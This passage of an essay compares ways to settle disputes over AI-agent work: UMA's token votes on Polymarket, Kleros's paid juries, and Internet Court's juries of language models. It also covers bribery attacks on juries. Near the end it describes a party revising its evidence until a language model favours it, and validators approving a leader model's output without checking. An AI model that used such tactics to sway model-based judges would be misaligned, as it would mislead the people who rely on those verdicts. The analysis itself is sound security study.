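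Few providers can supply such evidence in a form a smart contract can check. Nitro attestations qualify because only Amazon can issue them. Microsoft adds its own signature, but the full attestation is too complicated for a contract to verify directly. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Google's standard protected machines had no such signature, and Intel hadn't released the tools for its scheme. The Proof of Cloud alliance has people confirm in person who controls a machine, but this is slow and doesn't yet produce a record that contracts can read.

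The client could instead give the job to several independent operators and compare their results, which protects the result but not the data. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of running a compromised machine, independently of the others. With three operators, the chance that all three are compromised, leaving no result from an uncompromised machine for comparison, is about 0.01%. But the chance that at least one operator can read the client's sales records rises from 5% with a single operator to about 14% with three.

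## Token-holder votes in UMA's oracle and the disputes on Polymarket

Programs, proofs and attested hardware can't establish whether a market report is any good. An escrow could instead have a large group of people vote on the question and pay according to the result. Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, settles contested bets this way. Its smart contracts hold the bettors' money much as an escrow would, and pay it out based on outcomes reported by an oracle called UMA. When an outcome is disputed, the holders of UMA's token, also called UMA, make the final decision.

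### From a claim to a vote

A Polymarket share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. After the event, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's *Resolution* page, anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

Truebit starts the same way, but its contract can settle a dispute by carrying out one step of a computation. That doesn't work for a question such as whether a president wore a suit. On Polymarket, a first challenge starts a new round of proposals, and a second sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it for a day or two on the chat service Discord and then vote.

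Voters first submit a hash of their answer combined with a random number. A day later they reveal both, and the contract checks them against the hash. This keeps voters from copying each other, but it doesn't stop them from announcing their votes. Barron's (2026) describes a market that seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord.

Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked. The main rules are in UMA's *FAQs* and *DVM 2.0*, its description of the voting system.

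| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tokens that must take part | 5 million |
| Agreement needed | 65% of all staked tokens |
| Penalty for a wrong or missed vote | 0.1% of the voter's stake |
| Wait before withdrawing a stake | 7 days |
| If a vote falls short | Another round; after four failures, the question becomes deletable |

The penalties go to the voters on the winning side. A vote counts as wrong if it differs from the winning answer, because the contract has no other measure of the truth. UMA relies on a Schelling point, which is the answer people choose when each wants to match the others but they can't coordinate. When the question is who won the Super Bowl, that answer is the truth. If the truth is unclear, voters have to guess what the others will choose.

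The 65% rule also means that holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can block any verdict.

### What a false verdict costs

Under the security condition in UMA's older documentation, buying 51% of the tokens must cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the vote. UMA's *FAQs* now put the share at 65% of all tokens. An attacker may need fewer, since only staked tokens count. Suppose a token costs $1 and other voters have staked 20 million tokens, about the turnout that UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives for the period before a 2023 upgrade. The attacker would need 37.1 million tokens to hold 65% of all staked tokens, which would cost $37.1 million, or more if the purchases push up the price.

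But the attacker still owns those tokens after the vote and can sell them a week later. What the attack costs is mainly the fall in their price. A false verdict doesn't pay if

*q* × *G* ≤ *q* × *d* × *V* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *V* + *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is the profit if it does, *V* is the value of the attacker's tokens, *d* is the share of that value lost after a false verdict, *s* is the 0.1% penalty, and *c* covers other costs, such as bribes and bets lost in a failed attack.

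A holder might already have 5 million tokens, worth $5 million, and a 50% chance of swinging the vote. If a false verdict would cut the token's price by 10% and *c* is zero, the attack pays once the profit exceeds $505,000. If the price wouldn't fall at all, a profit of just over $5,000 is enough. The penalty hardly matters, and if the attack succeeds, the honest voters pay it because they are in the minority.

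UMA acknowledges that the token's price, not the penalty, is the real protection. It has always assumed that a corrupted vote would make the token worthless, but concedes in its *DVM 2.0 FAQ* that this is "probably not entirely true" because attackers could sell their tokens for something. The seven-day wait is meant to make them bear more of the loss. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the fall in price is unrelated to what an attacker gains from a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets.

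A lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper. An attacker can bribe voters instead of buying tokens, sometimes with a promised payment that costs the attacker nothing if the bribe works.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "Yes". Others challenged the proposal, but the oracle accepted it. Liu and colleagues treat the case as a security failure because public evidence contradicted the verdict.

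Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blamed a single large holder. News reports put that holder's share at about a quarter of the votes. UMA then required a simple majority, so if everyone voted, the holder still needed about a third of the remaining votes. The other voters may have shared the holder's interest, misread the evidence, or expected "Yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Of the three disputes discussed here, this one looks most like a captured vote, since the question was fairly clear and the answer was wrong.

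According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, Polymarket promised "systems, monitoring, and more" to prevent a repeat. In May 2025, UMA raised the share of votes an outcome needs from a simple majority to 65%. A holder with a quarter of the votes would now need 53% of the remaining votes to reach that threshold.

### Zelenskyy's suit

In a much larger market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a matching jacket and trousers that many news outlets called a suit. The first proposed answer was "Yes", but after a series of disputes UMA's voters settled on "No".

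This question was ambiguous. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't call it one. UMA had also ruled in May that a similar outfit didn't count, so voters who wanted to be consistent had a reason to choose "No".

Bettors accused large UMA holders of fixing the result. According to The Defiant, the market drew $242 million in trading, while all UMA tokens together were worth about $95 million, though trading volume overstates the incentive to manipulate the vote because it counts a share every time it changes hands. Still, more than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled, when people were largely betting on how UMA holders would vote. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur said there was no evidence of manipulation, and The Defiant found no proof of any.

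Ambiguity makes a captured vote harder to detect, and cheaper. A holder who votes for their own bet can defend either answer, and outsiders can't easily tell them from someone who honestly thinks the jacket wasn't a suit. The verdict is therefore less likely to drive away buyers of the token, which makes *d* smaller in the formula.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

A Polymarket market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026, drew more than $60 million in trading. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Nobody seriously doubted the sale, and two sister markets with later deadlines had already resolved to "Yes" without a dispute, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026).

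The dispute was over whether the sale also had to become public by the deadline. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes one bettor who argued that the written rule was only about a sale and didn't clearly require disclosure by that date. Polymarket then posted a notice that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that UMA's voters chose "No".

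A trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 told The Block that UMA has to follow Polymarket's rules and that Polymarket had changed them. If so, Polymarket made the important decision before UMA's token holders voted, and nobody needed to take control of the vote. Polymarket's *Resolution* page says that clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent, but bettors who read the original rule differently disagree about that intent.

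*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,549 clarifications across 185,550 Polymarket questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an outcome, but that timing alone doesn't show that they were unfair. According to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA*, clarifications have become Polymarket's main way of shaping outcomes, and UMA's voters usually treat them as authoritative.

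### Who votes, and who objects

Few proposals are disputed. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives about 1.5% for UMA as a whole. Token-holder votes are rarer still, because the first challenge on Polymarket only restarts the process. According to Webull, Polymarket told the *Wall Street Journal* that 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote.

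Many disputes are also trivial. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned proposals made too early, for example before a game had ended. But a low dispute rate doesn't show that proposals are accurate, because a false proposal that nobody challenges counts as undisputed.

A few large holders have much of the voting power. In mid-2025, the ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, according to The Defiant. In *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, Chepkova (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis from May 2026, which found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove that concentration has grown. Under the 65% rule, ten wallets with half of the staked tokens could block a verdict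 but not force one.

A month later, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders had half of the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Barron's examined a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had settled by vote over four months. Voters had active bets in 36 of them (72%), and in every case they voted for the outcome they had bet on. The gap between 20% and 72% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, so the two analyses probably covered different periods or defined a conflict of interest differently.

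The perfect match between bets and votes in Barron's sample doesn't show that the bets determined the votes, because someone who believes the answer is "No" has good reason both to buy "No" shares and to vote "No". A better test would check whether voters with bets reach different answers from voters without bets who have seen the same evidence.

A voter known as Scout defended the practice after UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the *Journal* that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest" and "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument is self-serving, but people with money on a question do have more reason to research it. However, they also gain from a favourable verdict whether or not it is correct.

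### Reforms and the present state

The most visible reform restricts who can propose outcomes, though anyone can still challenge a proposal. In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a managed version of the oracle for Polymarket. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that the first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA. Others can now qualify by making at least five proposals in six months with an accuracy above 95%.

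This should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change the voters. By mid-May 2026, there had already been more than 1,150 disputes that year, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket has also grown, so the share of markets that end in dispute may not have risen.

Polymarket's newer contracts rely more on trusted operators. In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the code that connects them to UMA's managed oracle. Administrators can change the bond, the challenge period and the list of proposers for individual questions, and only an approved party can finalise an answer. OpenZeppelin assumed that these operators are honest and competent. It also noted that the contracts do not limit how long a question may stay unresolved. If the oracle gets stuck, Polymarket's own administrator or arbitrator can settle the market.

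The managed oracle partly revives an old alternative to voting. In a survey of decentralized prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) trace the field to two designs from 2014. Truthcoin decided every outcome by vote, and a design from Princeton used trusted arbiters. Polymarket holds votes only on disputes, and the managed oracle gives appointed people more control over what happens before a dispute.

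Some competitors don't use token votes. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, decides disputes itself. Hyperliquid, a blockchain trading platform, has its validators run software that reads news feeds. This works for questions with a clear data source but wouldn't help much with the dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit.

Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but add a second level of review. Before each vote, their protocol estimates what someone could gain from a false result and requires at least that much stake behind the verdict. Anyone who thinks the verdict is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stakes of those who voted for that verdict and use them to compensate the victims. The penalty can then match the gain, but everyone has to trust the reviewer.

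*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation. *Strange Judges* (readon) notes that Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. For now, an outcome that has been challenged twice still goes to UMA's voters.

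### A vote on the heat-pump report

An agent escrow could use the same oracle. If the client challenged the provider's claim that the $1,000 report meets the agreed criteria, UMA's token holders would decide.

With only $1,000 at stake, there is little motive to buy the vote. The holder with $5 million in tokens would lose $5,000, five times what the job pays, if the price fell by 0.1%. But the price falls only if people learn of the false verdict. Traders and journalists followed the Ukraine market closely, whereas hardly anyone besides the client would notice that UMA had approved twenty pages of filler. If the price doesn't fall, even small frauds can be profitable, and a large holder could collect $500,000 from five hundred false verdicts on $1,000 jobs.

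Voters also have little reason to read the report. Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens at $1 each. A wrong vote costs $10. If a tenth of the 20 million staked tokens end up on the losing side, a correct vote earns about $1.11 from their penalties. The voter is therefore about $11 better off voting correctly than incorrectly, for what might be two hours of reading. Following whoever argues most confidently on Discord takes less time. Bettors on Polymarket at least look for evidence because they have money on the answer, but in a private job only the client and the provider have that incentive.

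Voters also need to see the work. UMA's *FAQs* say it can verify events with public, credible evidence, but showing the report to every token holder would amount to publishing it. The client would have paid $1,000 for something its competitors could read for free, and the provider couldn't sell it again. If the voters saw only a summary, whoever wrote it would strongly influence the verdict.

The bond can also discourage fair complaints. With bonds of $750, a winning challenger gets back its own bond and half of the provider's. A client that objects to the $1,000 report gains $1,375 if it wins and loses $750 if it doesn't, so objecting is profitable on average if the client's chance of winning is above 35%. For a $10 job, the chance has to be above 66%, and the client has to lock up 75 times the price. A smaller bond would fix this, but a provider could then claim payment for bad work at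 little risk.

The price of a small job also can't cover a careful vote. Liu and colleagues simulated their protocol on past Polymarket markets and estimated what it would have to pay voters to check the evidence. For 99% of the markets the protocol could secure, $120 or less was enough under moderate cost assumptions, and less than $500 was enough if checking was expensive. If one in a hundred jobs led to a $120 vote, the average cost would be $1.20 per job, which is 0.12% of the price of a $1,000 job but 12% of the price of a $10 job. These estimates come from public events that many people already follow, so a private report could well cost more to judge.

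As the Strategy dispute suggests, a client or escrow platform that can "clarify" the acceptance criteria after the provider submits the report can decide the case before anyone votes. The escrow contract should therefore record a hash of the criteria before work starts and require voters to ignore later additions unless both sides have signed them. If the criteria are vague, such as a requirement for a "thorough" report, voters will still face the same difficulty as UMA's voters did with the suit.

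## Kleros and its paid human juries

UMA lets every token holder vote but pays them too little to read a private report. Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that has run on Ethereum since 2019, draws a few jurors at random from a pool of volunteers and pays them to examine the evidence. The parties to an escrow can agree in advance to let Kleros settle any dispute, and the contract then pays the winner.

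### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) reports that the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth has no special advantage, but people choose it because they expect the stranger to choose it too. That makes it a focal point, or Schelling point, the same concept that UMA's votes rely on.

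Kleros also pays jurors for matching one another, on the theory that the honest answer is the one they all expect.

A focal point depends on who is guessing. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) describes a similar puzzle and suggests that many people would go to Times Square. Someone who went there would miss a stranger waiting at Grand Central.

### A disputed website

Lesaege and colleagues imagine that Alice, an entrepreneur in France, hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website. Suppose she puts $1,000 in escrow. Bob delivers the site, Alice complains it is much worse than agreed, and Bob insists he did what the contract required.

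Around 2022, Kleros's token holders approved a court for such disputes. Under Kleros's *KIP-48 Development Courts on xDai*, the court pays jurors in xDai, a token worth about a dollar, and requires them to stake PNK, Kleros's own token.

| Item | Development Court |
|---|---|
| Juror's fee | $30 |
| Minimum stake | 1,400 PNK |
| Loss for voting against the final verdict | 700 PNK |
| Time for evidence | 3.25 days |
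| Time for voting | About 5 days |
| Time to appeal | About 3.4 days |

With the usual three jurors, the fees come to $90. Under one common arrangement, Alice and Bob each deposit that amount, and the winner gets the deposit back. A side that doesn't pay loses by default.

The more PNK someone stakes, the more likely they are to be drawn as a juror. The draw can pick someone with a large stake twice, giving them two votes. The jurors read the evidence and the court's policy, then vote to refund Alice, pay Bob or, if the contract allows it, give Bob another week. They can also refuse to decide. The option with the most votes wins, so several similar options could split the votes of honest jurors.

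Suppose two jurors side with Alice and one with Bob. If nobody appeals, Alice gets her $1,000 back about 12 days after the dispute began. The two jurors who sided with her share the $90 in fees and the 700 PNK that the third juror loses.

Bob can appeal to a jury of seven, which costs $210. Each further appeal doubles the jury and adds one, for juries of 15, 31 and 63. After that, the case moves to a parent court, and appeals can continue up to Kleros's General Court.

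The final verdict also determines what earlier jurors earn. If Bob wins on appeal, the juror who first sided with him collects the whole $90 and 1,400 PNK from the other two. Jurors therefore have a reason to consider both how the other two will vote now and what a larger jury would decide later.

### Honest voting and its rivals

In a simplified case without appeals, each juror might earn 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. If the others vote honestly, a juror earns most by voting honestly too. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their vote alone. Always siding with the client and always choosing the first option on the list are also equilibria. The payments reward any shared answer equally, so jurors have a financial reason to vote honestly only if they expect most of the others to.

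Hochgürtel calls shared wrong answers "phony focal points" and gives a common prejudice as an example. She also argues that most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the answer were obvious. Lesaege and colleagues reply that some option will still seem more likely than the others. They may be right, but that option could be the one that looks right to someone who has barely read the evidence.

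In Kleros's first large trial, jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu from an internet joke. One picture was a portrait of a doge of Venice. Kleros's *Doges on Trial Part 3* points out that a juror who knew Venetian history might still vote "not doge" because the other jurors might not know it.

Jurors also need a reason to read the evidence. Let *f* be the fee, *D* the deposit at risk, *e* the cost of reading and *M* the number of jurors. A careful juror finds the winning answer with probability *p*, and a juror who guesses finds it with probability *t*. If the other jurors are careful, Lesaege and colleagues calculate the expected earnings as

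reading: (*f* + *D*) × *k* − *D* − *e*

guessing: (*f* + *D*) × *k* × *t* / *p* − *D*,

where *k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ.

Suppose PNK trades at 3 cents, so 700 PNK is worth $21. With three jurors, a $30 fee, $20 worth of reading, *p* = 80% and *t* = 50%, a careful juror earns about $9.60 and a guesser about $10.60. At 8 cents, the careful juror earns $9.30 and the guesser loses $2.70. A fall in the token's price can therefore make guessing more profitable than reading the evidence.

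In the doge trial, about 70% of votes were for "not doge", but a juror who always voted that way over roughly 150 disputes would have lost about 49 more deposits than they won. This calculation leaves out fees, which a court also pays to lazy jurors who happen to be right.

### A bribe that can cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's scheme for bribing voters in this kind of vote. Suppose Bob's website is good, and each juror in the majority again earns 10. Alice sets up a contract that promises 11 to any juror who votes for her and ends up in the minority.

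| | The others vote for Bob | The others vote for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for Bob | 10 | 0 |
| Juror votes for Alice | 11, from Alice | 10, from the court |

Voting for Alice pays more in both columns, and the jurors don't have to expect the attack to work, because she pays them if it fails. If all the jurors see this, they vote for her, nobody is in the minority, and she pays nothing. In general, the majority earns *P* and the attacker promises *P* + ε, where ε is any small amount.

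Kleros's rules make the promise more expensive. Suppose two jurors vote for Alice and a later jury reverses them. A juror who voted for Bob then collects $90 in fees and $42 in deposits (with PNK at 3 cents), while one who voted for Alice loses $21. Alice therefore has to promise each juror more than $153 ($132 + $21) to make voting for her the better choice in that case. She needs about $460 to make that promise to three jurors, but keeps it all if the verdict stands.

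### How well the defences work

Kleros defends against bribery mainly through appeals. To win by ordinary bribery, Alice has to bribe two of the first three jurors, then, on successive appeals, four of seven, eight of 15 and 16 of 31. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a design for similar courts on the Solana blockchain, prices each juror at the fee plus the deposit. Here that is $51, so bribing all 30 jurors would cost at least $1,530, more than the price of the website.

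But this works only if Bob keeps appealing. His three appeals would cost $210, $450 and $930. If he gives up after the first, Alice has to buy only six jurors, for $306. Schuh also points out that an attacker can pay the victim not to appeal.

According to Kleros, outsiders can help pay for an appeal and earn a reward if their side wins. This could help Bob if his case is clear, a funder notices it, and the funder believes that Alice won't corrupt the next jury.

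Appeals are a weaker defence against the P + epsilon bribe. Alice has to set aside more money, but a successful attack can still cost her nothing. Buterin considered a related defence, in which each round of voting decides who gets paid for the previous round. He warned that if jurors expect an attacker to corrupt a later round, even by actually paying bribes, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every earlier round.

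Lesaege and colleagues also suggest that jurors could accept the bribe only some of the time, so that most votes stay honest and a few jurors collect Alice's money. Buterin had already found this plan unstable, because if voting falsely pays better than voting honestly, a juror earns most by always voting falsely.

Bob could instead offer a counter-bribe. In the simplified game, he could promise his voters an extra 2 if he wins and 11 if he loses. Voting for him would then pay 12 instead of 11 if he wins, and 11 instead of 10 if he loses. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* suggests that even the simplest vote may be somewhat resistant to Alice's attack because a failed bribe can be expensive for her, but Bob shouldn't have to outbid her to collect money he has already earned.

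The last resort is a fork, in which token holders start a copy of Kleros with the verdict reversed and abandon the attacker's tokens. In 2020 this was still a proposal, although holders could have organised a fork informally. A fork might deter someone who buys half of all PNK, but few holders would split the system over a dispute about a $1,000 website. It also wouldn't return Bob's money. Schuh's design has no forks, but each court can use a different token as its stake, so an attacker who captures one court doesn't automatically control the others.

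Kleros reports that the doge trial showed a fair amount of resistance to P + epsilon attacks, a form of bribery. That is encouraging, but the jurors were judging pictures of dogs, so the result may not apply to disputes over agent services. The Development Court's terms also leave votes visible, so a briber can easily check how each juror voted.

### The record since 2019

By March 2023, Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes over curated lists, token listings, insurance, escrow and other matters, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). Aragon Court, a competitor with a similar design, had settled fewer than 50. A test version of Kleros's second-generation court reached 100 cases in September 2025, according to Kleros (2025). These totals don't show how many cases involved freelance work.

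Jurors in the doge trial usually agreed. Apart from cases with bribery attempts, only 16 first-round votes split two to one. But votes were visible as jurors cast them, so some jurors may have copied the others. Kleros tested this by counting losing votes cast after the majority was settled. It found 11, when a random voting order would be expected to produce about 13 and widespread copying should have produced far fewer.

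Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) reports that after a large rise in disputes in 2025, voting data suggested that visible votes influence other jurors. *KIP-87*, a proposal to add a court with hidden votes, says jurors tend to copy each other and appeal juries tend to follow earlier rulings. If so, an appeal may uphold a wrong verdict.

Jurors can also drift from the written rules. In the doge trial, 11 disputed pictures showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The policy asked only whether a picture contained a doge, but jurors rejected nine of the 11 and became less willing over time to accept them. Kleros describes this as a kind of precedent. The pattern made verdicts easier to predict but seems to contradict the policy.

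*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted in 2020 that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the idea that truth was the jurors' focal point remained a conjecture. High agreement among jurors doesn't confirm it, since they can agree on a wrong answer.

The best evidence on bias comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site where users volunteer as jurors. Kwan, Yang and Zhang found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to side with the seller. The effect shrank with experience, and they estimated that it changed at most 2% of outcomes.

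A juror's financial interest in the case could matter more. In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts with money in an insurance pool held over half the votes in several rounds and used them to reject a claim. The writer was involved in that case and admits bias. In another disputed claim, the final verdict favoured the claimant after one of the accounts changed its vote.

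### Do courts recognise the verdicts?

The escrow contract pays automatically, so Alice and Bob don't need a state court to enforce the verdict. The verdict's legal status matters if the loser sues to get the money back, or if a faulty website causes $20,000 in damage and the escrow holds only $1,000.

If Kleros's verdicts were arbitral awards, courts in more than 170 jurisdictions could enforce them under the 1958 New York Convention. Kleros has claimed that its process fits within binding arbitration. Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller disagree, arguing that arbitrators must look for the best-justified answer and give reasons for it, whereas Kleros pays jurors to predict how the majority will vote.

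The objection about jurors' motives is debatable, since a juror can study the evidence carefully and still collect the fee. The lack of deliberation is harder to dismiss, because although some Kleros jurors post justifications, jurors don't have to debate the case with one another or answer the loser's arguments.

In 2021, a Mexican court enforced an award based on a Kleros vote in a dispute over a lease. A conventional arbitrator had adopted the jurors' decision and issued the award, so the case doesn't establish that a Kleros verdict is enforceable by itself. Using an arbitrator this way also adds a fee.

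Kleros's chief executive, Ast, raised several open questions in *Closing the Justice Gap in the Metaverse Age*, a presentation to UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. They include whether arbitrators may be anonymous or have a financial interest in the dispute, and whether agents can be parties or arbitrators.

### Technical work and jurors who ask a model

Kleros's current courts admit anyone with enough stake, without checking identity or expertise, as Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors* explains. Volunteers choose the courts that suit their skills, and those who choose badly should lose money over time. Schuh's design can instead require a credential, such as membership in a professional society.

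The fee also limits how carefully a juror can review the work. If an expert charges a third of the $1,000 price for a two-hour review of the heat-pump report, $30 covers about 11 minutes. Even a qualified juror who finds a subtle fault in Bob's code has to wonder whether the other two will notice it. Critics call this the "lowest common denominator" risk. In Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, the Kleros team responds to related criticism by arguing that stakes make lazy voting unprofitable on average. Stakes may encourage effort, but jurors can still lack the knowledge to judge the work.

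Larger juries help only if jurors are right more often than not. If each juror has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors and about 87% with 31. If each has a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and 13%. An appeal to a larger jury can therefore make the wrong verdict more likely when most jurors would miss the fault, unless Bob or Alice can explain it clearly.

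Jurors who consult a language model may know more, but their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time. By majority vote, three independent jurors reach the right verdict in about 90% of cases, and 31 do so in more than 99.9%. If all the jurors follow the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, a jury of either size is right in only 80% of cases.

The model's answer can also become the focal point. A juror who spots a mistake in the answer but expects the others to follow it earns more by voting the same way. Hiding the votes doesn't prevent this, because each juror can consult the model separately. Bob could also test his evidence on a popular model and revise it until the model's answer favors him. If the jurors only pass on a model's answer, he and Alice have paid $90 for an answer that costs a few cents.

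### When the jury costs more than the job

A three-person jury costs $90 at $30 per juror, which is more than the sum in dispute if the job pays less than that. Kleros has also proposed an Oracle Court that would pay each juror 0.02 ether. With ether at $3,000, a three-person jury there would cost $180.

If the winner gets the deposit back, disputing a job worth *V* pays on average when the client's chance of winning is above

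90 / (*V* + 90).

Disputing a job pays for the client only if its chance of winning is above about 8% for a $1,000 job, or 90% for a $10 job. The deposit rule can also hurt honest providers. If a client disputes good work on a $10 job, the provider loses by default unless it deposits $90, and defending the job pays only if the provider's chance of winning is above 90%.

Appeals soon cost too much even for larger jobs. In a $1,000 dispute, the fees for juries of three, seven and 15 add up to $750. Adding a jury of 31 raises the total to $1,680.

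Cheaper juries are possible. Lesaege and colleagues expect that very small disputes will sometimes have to start with one juror, who would cost $30 here. That juror has no other votes to match, so only the prospect of an appeal gives them a reason to be careful. In Schuh's worked example, three jurors paid $5 each settle a $2,000 freelance dispute in about four days, but $5 covers less than two minutes of reading at the expert's rate.

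As with UMA's votes, the average cost per job is much lower if disputes are rare. If one job in a hundred goes to a $90 jury, the average is 90 cents per job. The 12-day wait is harder to spread across jobs, and a provider whose job is disputed may wait 12 days to be paid for work it finished in a minute.

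## Internet Court and its juries of language models

In Internet Court, two agents write an agreement in ordinary English and put money in escrow. If they later disagree, a panel of language models decides who gets the money. Internet Court is built on the idea that if every juror on a Kleros panel consults the same language model, the parties might as well ask language models directly.

A group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court as an open standard on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The article discloses a commercial link to one of the companies it covers. The standard combines existing protocols, including ERC-8004 for identity, ERC-8183 for the job and x402 for payment, into one process. Disputes can go to Kleros, UMA or GenLayer, a blockchain whose contracts can read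 web pages and query language models.

### An agreement in plain English

Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) includes instructions for agents that date from March, four months before the launch. One agent, Party A, creates the agreement and writes a statement for the jury to evaluate, guidelines for evaluating it, and rules on what evidence each side may submit. Once Party B accepts, the contract settles immediately without a jury if both sides propose the same outcome. Otherwise, either side can raise a dispute, and each submits its evidence. The jury finds for Party A if the evidence supports the statement and for Party B if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence is insufficient, the jury returns "undetermined".

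A client has to word the statement carefully. In the sample agreement, the statement is that the deliverable meets the specification, and Party A supplies the proof of delivery. Only Party A deposits money in the sample commands, so the sample suits a provider that stakes its own money on its work. The client of the heat-pump report is Party A because it funds the escrow. If it copied the sample statement, it would get a refund for a good report, so it has to write that the report does not meet the specification.

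Ambiguous evidence also favours Party A. Under the sample guidelines, the jury should lean towards "undetermined" in such cases, which the guidelines describe as a verdict in which neither party prevails. The contract nevertheless sends the whole escrow to Party A, so the client would get its $1,000 back and keep the report.

The jury might see little of the report. Evidence must be plain text, without files or links, and the sample sets a limit of 10,000 characters per side. A twenty-page report with 3,000 characters per page would be six times the limit, so the jury would read only the provider's choice of extracts and the client's choice of complaints. The parties can remove the limit, but the contract stores evidence publicly, so submitting the full report would publish it.

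Each side can submit evidence only once, so whoever submits second can answer the other's evidence without facing a reply. Both sides therefore have a reason to wait until just before the deadline, which in the sample is 24 hours after the dispute begins.

### Five validators and a leader

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* (2025) explains how the network reaches a verdict. The network randomly picks five validators, which are computers that each run a language model, such as a version of GPT, Claude or Llama. One becomes the leader, and its model examines the case and proposes a result. The other four run the same task on their own models and vote on whether to accept the leader's result. If a majority accepts it, the result stands unless someone appeals. Otherwise, a new leader takes over and the process starts again.

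The validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another as Kleros jurors can when votes are visible. But they have to compare their answers with the leader's, and an operator could save the cost of running a model by simply agreeing, which is the verifier's dilemma again. If the leader's vote counts towards the majority, two validators that agree without checking are enough to approve anything the leader proposes.

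When no proposal wins a majority, GenLayer leaves the contract unchanged, whereas an "undetermined" verdict pays Party A. Under the March instructions, the parties can only wait for a verdict at this stage, so the money could stay locked if the jury never agrees.

A bridge, which is software that passes messages between blockchains, carries the verdict from GenLayer to the blockchain that holds the escrow. Anyone who could forge such a message could release the money without a jury, so the parties have to trust the bridge as well as the models.

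### Equivalent answers

Staked re-execution becomes difficult when two honest runs of a language model produce different words. GenLayer lets the developer of each contract define which differences matter. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* gives an example in which validators reporting on a football match must agree on the winner and the score, but their explanations may differ. A contract for the heat-pump dispute could likewise compare the verdicts and ignore the reasoning. For longer texts, a model can compare two answers, or check the leader's answer against the source and a list of criteria.

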